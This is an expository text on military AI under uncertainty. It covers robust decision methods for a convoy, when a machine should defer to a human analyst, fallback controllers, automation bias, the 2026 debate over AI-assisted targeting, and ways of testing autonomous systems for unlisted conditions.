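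RAND researchers have applied these ideas to weapons stocks. In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Loeb (2005) objected that the process for buying precision-guided munitions predicted demand from a few specific war scenarios and did not treat cost as an integral factor. Planners therefore could not readily compare the cost and effectiveness of different stocks across many possible wars. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied Robust Decision Making to the mix of air-delivered munitions. Their method can also test adaptive strategies, which change as events unfold. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended the method for planning future Air Force capabilities.

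RAND calls the munitions study a proof-of-concept demonstration. It shows that analysts can apply the method to a real defence problem, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison of stocks bought with and without the method. The method also suits decisions that take months better than decisions about a convoy that leaves tonight, though analysts could work out a rule like the one above in advance and give it to the unit.

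Robust Decision Making searches far more conditions than a table of four scenarios does, so it is better at finding new combinations of known conditions. But it varies only the quantities in the model, so a thousand combinations of blockades and lost bridges would not include a flooded southern road unless someone had modeled water levels.

### Info-gap theory and the dispute over it

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed info-gap theory, which starts from a best estimate and a result that the decision-maker requires. It then asks how wrong the estimate can be before a plan misses the requirement. If 𝒰(*h*) contains every possibility within a distance *h* of the estimate, the robustness of plan *x* is

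$$\hat{h}(x) = \max\Big\{h : \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}(h)} \mathbb{E}_P[L(x)] \le L_{\text{required}}\Big\}.$$

These figures come from the earlier convoy formulas, with *h* in place of *e*. If the commander requires an expected delay of at most seven hours, the short route tolerates an error of 2.8 percentage points, the split convoy 5.5 and the long route 7.3, so the long route is the most robust. If the requirement is six hours, the long route fails even when the estimate is exactly right, and the split convoy tolerates more error (1.7 points) than the short route (1.0). A stricter requirement therefore leaves less room for error in the estimate. The commander can see this trade-off without having to say how large the error might be.

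Moshe Sniedovich, an Australian operations researcher, argued that info-gap theory is a form of the much older worst-case analysis, although its supporters presented it as new. He also argued that it examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate, which makes little sense for a theory meant for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be very poor.

A mountain crossing illustrates the second objection. The forecast is −4°C. Road A is passable from −9°C to 1°C. Road B is passable at every temperature except between −1°C and 0°C, when freezing rain coats it with ice. Under info-gap theory, road A has a robustness of five degrees and road B three, so A ranks higher. But if the forecast is close to worthless, B is the better choice because only a one-degree range closes it.

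Ben-Haim replied that worst-case analysis requires the analyst to know how bad things can get, while info-gap theory sets no limit on *h* and requires only an estimate and a goal. He also said the theory does not assume that the truth lies near the estimate. The decision-maker uses it to find how much error each plan can tolerate, then judges separately whether that is enough.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, since the formula contains a worst case for each value of *h*. But the two methods do require different information from the analyst, as Ben-Haim says, and a commander may well find it easier to state a required arrival time than a worst possible error. The objection about neighbourhoods matters more for unforeseen conditions. Road A is a sensible choice if the forecast is usually right to within four degrees, but no value of *h* in the convoy calculation includes the flood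 on the southern road, because the flood is not a large error in the probability of a known event.

### Margins, diversity and reversibility

A reserve of supplies at the front can protect the unit from a late convoy whatever caused the delay, so the planner does not have to name the event or estimate its probability. With a 12-hour reserve, only the long route is safe in all four listed scenarios. With a 40-hour reserve, the split convoy's average delay stays within the limit in those four and in the flood, while the short and long routes each exceed it in one scenario. Reserves cost money, fill trucks and give the enemy a target. Someone also has to decide how large they should be, and a 40-hour reserve would not have covered the long route's 80-hour delay in the flood.

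Diversity protects against any event that affects only some of the alternatives. The split convoy did fairly well in the flood, although nobody had designed it for floods, because half the trucks were on the other road. Splitting would not have helped if one flood had covered both roads, just as a second camera did little for the truck in dust. It also leaves each half with fewer guards, a drawback that does not appear in a table of delays.

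Reversibility means being able to change the decision after learning more. Suppose a drone flies ahead of the convoy on the short route, so that the trucks can turn back before a blockade or a missing bridge and take the long route with two extra hours of delay. The delays in the four listed scenarios become 2, 6, 11 and 14 hours, and the expected delay falls to 3.8 hours, lower than for any of the three original plans. Even if the drone missed half the blockades and missing bridges, the expected delay would be 4.6 hours.

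When the drone works, the greatest regret is two hours. Adding the flood doesn't change this, because the convoy never needs the southern road in that scenario. The long route still has a slightly lower CVaR for the worst 10% (9.6 hours against 11.6), but being able to turn back improves the results far more than any choice among the three original plans.

Turning back requires a road wide enough for trucks to turn, a working radio link and a timely warning. An opponent can let the drone pass and block the road behind the convoy. The plan also assumes that the other road is open. The list now includes both a blocked northern road and a flooded southern one, and if the opponent causes both on the same day, the convoy will turn back from the north and drive towards the flood.

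## Dividing decisions between people and machines

A drone scouting ahead of a convoy photographs a bridge, and its software reports with 90% confidence that the bridge is intact. The trucks can drive on, or the software can first send the picture to an analyst. Deferral means handing a case to a person because the machine's answer is too uncertain. It is worthwhile only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

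### When to ask a person

Suppose the commander judges a wrong answer to be 20 times as bad as asking the analyst. If the analyst is always right, the machine should ask when its own chance of error exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%, because the expected harm from answering alone is then greater than the harm from asking.

Analysts also make mistakes. If the analyst is wrong 10% of the time, asking costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the threshold rises to 15%. In general, let *L* be the cost of an error, *a* the cost of asking, and *m* and *h* the chances that the machine and the human are wrong. The machine should ask when

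$$m > \frac{a}{L} + h.$$

The value of *h* has to reflect the cases that the machine would hand to a person, which are often hard for people too. An analyst who misreads 10% of ordinary pictures may misread 30% of dusty ones, in which case the threshold for dusty pictures is 35%.

A miscalibrated machine may answer alone when it should refer a picture to a person, or refer one when it should answer alone. Suppose the threshold is a 15% chance of error. If the machine estimates 10% for pictures that it actually gets wrong 25% of the time, it answers alone, with an average loss of 5 instead of the 3 from referring them. If it estimates 20% and the true figure is 5%, it refers them, with a loss of 3 instead of the average of 1 from answering alone.

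Time pressure changes both *a* and *h*. If haste raises the analyst's error rate to 25% and the loss from delay is now 3, the threshold becomes 40%. The machine should then keep an answer with a 35% chance of error, although this is hardly safe, because the expected loss is 7 if it keeps the answer and 8 if it asks the analyst.

Deferred cases also tend to arrive together. A roadside node that records 400 vehicles a day and defers 5% of them creates 40 minutes of work for an analyst who spends two minutes on each deferred case. If dust raises the deferred share to 50%, the work takes nearly seven hours, and the same dust probably affects the neighbouring nodes. If all errors are equally serious, an analyst who can't review everything should get the cases where *m* − *h* is largest, which are not always those where the machine's uncertainty is highest.

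A single threshold can also make control pass back and forth as the estimate fluctuates around it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the usual remedy, hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction. For example, a machine could hand over control when its chance of error rises above 6% and take it back only when the chance falls below 4%.

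### Fixed thresholds and learned ones

Commanders can set certainty thresholds before a mission. In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed proposed that the US military attach a measure of uncertainty to every piece of digital information and let commanders decide how much certainty each kind of action requires. Her example is a catalogue of objects in space. An identification with more than 95% certainty goes straight into the catalogue. If the certainty is between 75% and 95%, the software looks for a match in signals intelligence that is more than 75% certain, or sends the case to a person.

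The 95% limit matches the earlier rule when the cost ratio is 20 to 1 and the person is never wrong. The second route can be less strict than the first. Suppose two objects are equally likely, and the sensor and the intercepted signals each indicate the same one with 80% certainty. If their errors are independent, the combined certainty is 94%, which is below the 95% limit. If they share a source of error, the combined certainty is lower still.

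A fixed confidence threshold also does not account for differences in what people are good at. In this invented example, the machine's confidence is equally low for two kinds of picture.

| Picture | Machine is wrong | Analyst is wrong | Cost of answering alone | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge partly hidden by trees | 20% | 5% | 4 | 2 |
| Infrared image at night | 20% | 40% | 4 | 9 |

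If the two kinds are equally common, the average loss is 4 when the machine answers every case alone, 5.5 when it asks a person about every case, and 3 when it asks only about the partly hidden bridges.

Methods that learn when to defer look for such differences in past cases. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Collect examples with known correct answers, and record what both the machine and the analyst answered.
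2. Train one model to predict when the machine will be wrong and another to predict when the analyst will be.
3. For each new case, ask the analyst if the difference between the two predicted chances of error exceeds *a*/*L*.

A more ambitious version trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, to minimise the average of

$$(1-r)\,L\,e_m + r\,(a + L\,e_h),$$

where *r* is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it answers, and *e*ₘ and *e*ₕ are 1 when the machine and the analyst, respectively, are wrong. A small network on a drone can then concentrate on the pictures it will classify itself. The drawback is that it may be especially poor at the others, and it will have to classify those too if jamming cuts the link to the analyst.

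Both versions need many examples of human answers, and those examples reflect only how well the people who gave them performed. A rule fitted to rested analysts may therefore defer too often to exhausted ones. Nobody can record how well analysts handle a kind of event that has not been anticipated.

### When nobody can be reached

A machine without a link to a person needs a fallback. The main options are to slow down, stop, return or hand control to a simpler program.

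| Fallback | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Dust shortens the distance the sensors can see | The road is under fire |
| Stop | There may be an obstacle ahead | The vehicle blocks the trucks behind it |
| Return | The route back is still clear | The enemy follows the vehicle to its base |
| Switch to a simple controller | The learned controller fails but the sensors and brakes work | The ground breaks an assumption in the safety proof |

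In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be learned, normally drives the vehicle. A monitor continually checks that a simpler, verified controller could still take over safely, and switches to it before a safe takeover becomes impossible.

Suppose the simple controller only brakes. A truck with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *b* needs a stopping distance of

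$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the truck needs 30 metres to stop, so the monitor must start braking while any obstacle is at least that far away. If wet ground halves the deceleration, the truck needs 55 metres, and a monitor that still uses 30 will brake too late even though both programs work as designed. Slowing to 5 metres per second reduces the stopping distance on wet ground to 15 metres, which is why slowing down is often a good first response.

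No fallback is safe everywhere, because an action's safety depends on the surroundings, and a machine often needs its fallback when it has misjudged them. Opponents can also exploit a fallback they know about. If trucks stop whenever they lose radio contact, a jammer can halt the convoy wherever the enemy chooses. If they keep going, they may drive onto a broken bridge.

Planners can reduce the danger by choosing a different fallback for each stretch of road, such as turning back before the halfway point and continuing after it. But if every truck follows the same instruction, the fallback itself becomes a common cause of failure, because 20 trucks may try to turn round at once on a narrow road. An earlier warning would give people more time to step in. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system reaches the edge of its operating envelope, but note that this edge can be hard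 to detect.

### Machines that report their own competence

Asking before the mission avoids much of the time pressure. In 2019, DARPA announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme to build systems that report how well they can do a task under given conditions. In a statement that Reed quotes, DARPA argued that people trust autonomous systems less, and work with them less effectively, when those systems cannot assess and communicate their own competence.

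A competence report might cover a whole drive at night in rain, whereas a classifier's confidence applies to a single answer, such as its label for one picture of a bridge. A commander can use a competence report to choose a vehicle, change the route or wait for daylight.

A reported success rate should come with the amount of evidence behind it. Suppose vehicle A has completed 920 of 1,000 night drives in rain, and vehicle B has completed 49 of 50. The success rates are 92% and 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 90% to 94% for A and from 89% to nearly 100% for B. Vehicle B is probably better, though its 50 drives may all have been on the same paved road.

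When nobody has tested a condition, the accurate report is "no experience". That report is useful, but the radar experiments showed that it doesn't mean the machine will fail.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), it can lead people to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it, which weakens their control over the system. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable.

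Both errors appear in accounts of military accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. The systems' automated tracking and identification failed, and the organisation's established practice favoured the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

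Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They relied on the algorithm too much if they gave up a right answer because of its wrong advice, and too little if they kept a wrong answer despite its right advice. The researchers also varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had received.

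People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot show whether individuals go through the same stages as they learn. If they do, a short introductory course could make soldiers over-reliant, and only longer training would correct it.

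Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. The 2026 study tested that assumption by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in May 2025, about two years or more after the public, and attitudes to AI may have changed by then. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they answered an online survey rather than responding to real alarms.

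The same paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This can be harmless until conditions change. Suppose people catch 80% of the errors made by a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 20% of those made by a machine that is wrong 1% of the time. The better machine still leaves uncaught errors in fewer cases, 0.8% instead of 2%. But if dust raises its error rate to 10% before people become more careful, 8% of cases end in an uncaught error, four times the worse machine's 2%.

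### Whether a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the common assumption that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

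| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people alone were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People and AI together usually outperform people alone, but not whichever of the two does better alone. In one experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

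A more recent analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the broad agreement with the 2024 result is more persuasive than the exact figures.

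These results don't justify removing people from military decisions. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, and researchers could check afterwards whether the people or the AI had done better. A commander facing an unforeseen scenario doesn't have that information, and a machine that was better on dry roads may be worse on flooded ones. The results do suggest that having a person approve every recommendation is often a poor use of that person. In the 2026 analysis, experiments tended to have better results when people and AI did different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

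The 2024 analysis found that displaying the machine's confidence, to help people decide when to rely on it, made no significant difference to how well the two performed together. This average may hide cases where it helps, because a confidence figure is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones and the user can act on the doubtful ones. In the earlier tests of clicks on a screen, the stated confidence of some commercial models barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

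The message could also show how the uncertainty affects the decision. "There is a 10% chance that the northern road is blocked" leaves the commander to work out whether to take that road. A fuller version might be "The northern road is better if the chance of a blockage is below 17%. We estimate 10%, based only on dry days." The commander can then see how far the estimate is from the threshold, and that it is less reliable on a rainy day. Neither meta-analysis compared formats like these, so their value remains to be tested.

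Some displays encourage misplaced trust. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns about language-model assistants that offer to do everything from finding enemy units to commanding vehicles. Conversing in ordinary language encourages users to think of such a system as a companion, and they are likely to use it for tasks for which nobody has validated it. The paper advises commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how the operator understands its output.

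### Who sets the acceptable risk

The threshold for asking depends on how much worse an error is than a delay, which is a judgement about values. Reed gives that judgement to commanders. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas (2026) points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. Without a stated figure, an engineer who chooses a default setting may end up deciding how much risk to civilians or soldiers is acceptable.

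Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants, shows why the choice of threshold matters. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues say those reports are probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted.

The 2018 workshop's idea of adapting the risk preference to the soldier's state makes sense only as a change in *h*, the soldier's chance of error, with the cost of an error left unchanged. If fatigue raises *h* from 10% to 25%, the threshold for asking rises from 15% to 30%, or the machine can send the case to someone who is rested.

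Letting the soldier's mood change *L* would be much more dangerous. A frightened soldier may accept a greater risk to civilians than the commander would, and an exhausted one may approve anything that ends the shift. The commander's limits should hold in both cases. The machine would also have to estimate fatigue from signs such as pulse or reaction time, which would add another uncertain measurement to the decision.

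### The 2026 dispute over checking targets

In May 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that AI-supported targeting, using the Maven Smart System and a related data platform, had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and to shorten targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The statement also says the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours, which presumably refers to a different part of the process. It doesn't give an error rate or say how long people spent checking each target.

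Supporters of this speed argue that the side that decides faster has the advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) that the tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Software that sorts the data might also give people more time for harder questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says this would happen "in a perfect world", and adds that AI also moves elements of judgement into the system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions.

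Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research organisations.

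Hegseth and the critics could both be right, because a person can make every decision without having time to check the information behind it. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said that Central Command had built a system able to handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, according to Lyngaas. A single officer could not properly check a target every 86 seconds, but about 21 people working eight-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each. The speed alone doesn't prove that checking was inadequate.

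The number of reviewers and the time they spent would be much better evidence, but the official statements include neither. Stanley says that in Iraq and Afghanistan, "scaling operations meant scaling people", and presents the new system as a fundamental shift from that. If targets increase tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have on average a tenth as much time for each target.

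The strike on an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In May, Lyngaas reported that the Pentagon was still investigating and that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role.

More time helps only if reviewers have independent information. Suppose an outdated database lists a building as a barracks, and the software recommends it as a target on that basis. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will approve it whether the check takes ten seconds or ten minutes. A recent photograph, or a call to someone who knows the town, could reveal the mistake.

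## Testing a system for conditions nobody has listed

Suppose the obstacle detector on the convoy's lead truck completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Testers usually take as their upper limit the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%.$$

For any large number of trials *n* without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To show that the failure rate is below one in 200, the testers would need 598 trials with no failures.

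### Why more of the same trials do not help

The 1% limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a fraction *w* of real use lies outside them and nothing is known about it, the system might fail there every time, so the overall limit is

$$(1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w.$$

With *w* at 5% and 300 trials, that is about 6%. Ten times as many trials would lower it only to 5.1%, and a hundred times as many to 5.01%, because the extra trials provide no information about the other 5%.

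Moving some of the trials to the neglected conditions helps far more. If the testers run 240 trials in the usual conditions and 60 in the neglected ones, again without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 1.25% for the first group and 5% for the second, and the overall limit falls to about 1.4%. But they can do this only if they know what the neglected conditions are. The assumption that neglected conditions arise 5% of the time is also a judgement, since nobody can count how often an unlisted event will occur.

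The trials must be independent too. If the testers run ten trials a day for 30 days, and each day's weather makes all ten succeed or fail together, the 300 trials count as only 30. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%, even for familiar conditions.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial test design spreads a small number of trials over many combinations of known conditions. These four trials cover every pairing of three yes-or-no conditions:

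| Trial | Dust | Darkness | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten such conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials cover every pair and 12 cover every set of three. The four trials above would miss a fault that appears only when dust, darkness and jamming occur together.

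Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology traced past software failures to the conditions that triggered them. One condition or a pair accounted for 97% of failures in recalled medical devices and 76% in a web browser, where a few failures occurred only when six conditions were present at once. Those programs were conventional software, which tends to fail abruptly at a faulty line of code. A neural network's performance often declines gradually, for example as dust thickens, so a single trial labelled "dust" may not reveal much.

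Even testing every pair of conditions can take more trials than are practical in the field. Eight vehicle types, seven sites and four kinds of weather make 224 combinations, and covering every pair takes at least 56 trials. The roadside vehicle detector's developers could record only 17 pairings of vehicle and site.

### Searching a simulator for failures

In a simulator, a program can look for failures directly. Adaptive stress testing treats this as a game against the system under test:

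1. The search program controls the disturbances *z* at each moment, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of another vehicle.
2. It runs the simulation and scores the result. The score is higher if the system fails or comes close to failing, and higher again if the disturbances were likely ones.
3. It uses the scores to choose better disturbances, often by reinforcement learning, and repeats.

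The aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail:

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t) \quad\text{subject to failure}.$$

Suppose a truck will hit an obstacle if its camera has a one-in-a-million burst of noise, or if two ordinary gusts of dust arrive in succession, each with a chance of one in 100. The two gusts together have a chance of one in 10,000, so the search should report them as the more likely path to failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and found simulated encounters in which aircraft still came dangerously close.

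The search produces examples of failure, which engineers can study and fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It may also find no failures because it covered the wrong conditions.

Importance sampling does estimate the rate. It draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each result less weight to compensate. If *p*(*z*) is the true probability of conditions *z* and *q*(*z*) is the probability used in the simulation, the estimate from *N* runs is

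$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure in run } i\}\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}.$$

Suppose heavy dust occurs in one run in 1,000, and the detector fails in a tenth of those runs and never otherwise. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling needs about a million runs to estimate that rate to within 10%. If the simulator produces heavy dust in half the runs, each failure gets a weight of 0.002, and 1,900 runs are enough for the same precision.

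Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reported that a related method made evaluating automated cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They could calculate the true probabilities from extensive records of ordinary driving. An army has no comparable records for an opponent's next deception, and if *p*(*z*) is wrong, the estimate will be wrong however many simulations are run. The method also cannot test any condition missing from the simulator.

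### People who try to defeat the system

A red team is a group assigned to make a system fail. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which DARPA engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

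The robot had learned from people walking, so more recordings of the same kind would have made its test results look better without helping it against the box. A red team is therefore the most direct way to find events that nobody on the development team has listed.

Red-team results are hard to turn into a probability because they depend on how inventive the team is and how much time it has. If a team succeeds in eight attempts out of eight, that doesn't mean every real intruder would get through. It may be more useful to measure how many hours a competent team needs to find its first successful trick, and to measure this again after engineers have fixed the weaknesses already found.

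### Holding back a season or a sensor

Testers can also treat a known condition as if it were unforeseen. They remove every recording from one winter, one site or one type of sensor, build the system without them, and test it on what they removed. A test of this kind revealed that the roadside-fibre classifier lost accuracy at a second site. An ordinary random split of the first site's recordings would not have revealed this.

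When engineers test a system on conditions held back from training, the sample size is the number of those conditions, however many recordings each contains. Suppose they hold back each of seven sites in turn and the system passes at all seven. Even if future sites resemble those seven as closely as the seven resemble each other, the system could fail at up to 35% of future sites, at the 95% confidence level. A battlefield that an opponent has chosen may resemble the seven sites much less.

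The held-back condition also stops being a surprise once the engineers have used it. If they test ten versions on the same winter and keep the best, they have in effect trained the system for that winter. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme guarded against this by hiding the changes from the teams it tested. An army could do the same by giving one season's recordings to an independent office and limiting how often developers may test on them.

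### From the simulator to the field

A simulator can run more trials in a night than an army can in a year, but it leaves out some real-world conditions. In the radar study, for example, networks trained on clean simulated images got most of the measured images wrong.

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same cases in a simulator and on a real track. Suppose a truck passes 40 cases in the simulator but fails four of them on the track. The simulator's passes were wrong 10% of the time, and with only 40 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. With an error rate in that range, a million simulated passes would not support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

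Failures found in a simulator are more useful than passes, because testers can repeat the worst ones on the track to see which are real. This concentrates expensive field trials on cases that are likely to reveal a problem. Testers should also add some cases at random, or they will miss failures that occur only in the field.

### Scoring the uncertainty

A test of uncertainty quantification has to score the stated uncertainty as well as the answers. A proper scoring rule is one that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score has this property. If an event has probability *p* and the system states *q*, the expected score is

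$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Lower values are better. The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, so it doesn't depend on the system.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but treats rare events very differently from the Brier score. Suppose one system gives a blockage a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the blockage happens. The two systems get nearly equal Brier scores, 0.98 and 1.00, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score suits a commander who worries about false near-certainty, though it becomes infinite if an event given zero probability happens even once.

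Other scores better reflect how people use the system. In this invented example, software checks pictures of bridges, answers when it is confident and refers the rest to an analyst. It also estimates each bridge's width, with an interval meant to contain the true width 90% of the time. As in the earlier bridge example, a wrong answer counts as 20 times worse than asking the analyst, who is assumed to be always right.

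| | Clear air | Dust | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Intervals that contain the true width | 92% | 52% | 90% |
| Cases the software answers itself | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Errors among those answers | 2% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Average cost per case | 0.46 | 3.40 | 0.61 |

In the last column, the intervals meet their 90% target exactly, and the average cost is well below the cost of 1 for referring every picture. In dust, however, a quarter of the software's own answers are wrong, and referring every picture would cut the cost from 3.40 to 1. Only one picture in 20 is dusty, so these cases barely affect the average. If the army moved the same software to a desert where half the pictures were dusty, coverage would fall to 72% and the average cost would rise to 1.93.

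Testers should therefore report every score by condition and set a minimum for each one. This takes more data. If the intervals cover nine of 30 dusty cases, the true coverage could be anywhere from 15% to 49%, which is clearly too low. With only three dusty cases, testers could not distinguish a serious fault from bad luck. They also cannot report a score for a condition that nobody recorded. If nobody noted the dust, they can report only the last column.

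### The rules for testing autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.) The rules apply whichever purchasing route a weapon takes, and four of them bear on unforeseen conditions:

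- Testing must be realistic, allow for opponents who adapt, and include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".
- Testers must verify that any AI is robust "according to design requirements".
- They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.
- After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing.

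The second rule covers only conditions written into the requirements. The last two are better suited to events nobody listed, because they require a way to notice and correct what testing misses. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" and has an under secretary oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, don't need this review, and neither do some defensive systems. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on reporting such waivers, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal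 Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the provision.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles or to software that is not part of a weapon, so it would not cover the convoy's trucks or its route planner. It is less clear whether it covers targeting software that only makes recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

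Testers can find more detailed guidance in a December 2024 department manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and in a February 2025 guidebook on testing during development.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December no updated version appeared to be public, although the department may have issued one without publishing it.

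The memorandum also defines robustness more broadly than the directive's testing rule does, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the test rules adopt that definition, testers will have to look beyond the listed requirements, but someone will still have to decide which outside conditions to try. The memorandum called for standard test methods within 120 days and for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

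Readers disagree about the memorandum's overall direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, see a continued push for speed, and object that no office is responsible for assurance and no money is set aside for it. They slightly overstate the first point, because the memorandum assigns the test methods to named officials, but they are right that it directs no funding to that work.

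### A smaller test office

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently judges whether weapons work before troops receive them. The director oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and decides what data to collect once the weapons are in use.

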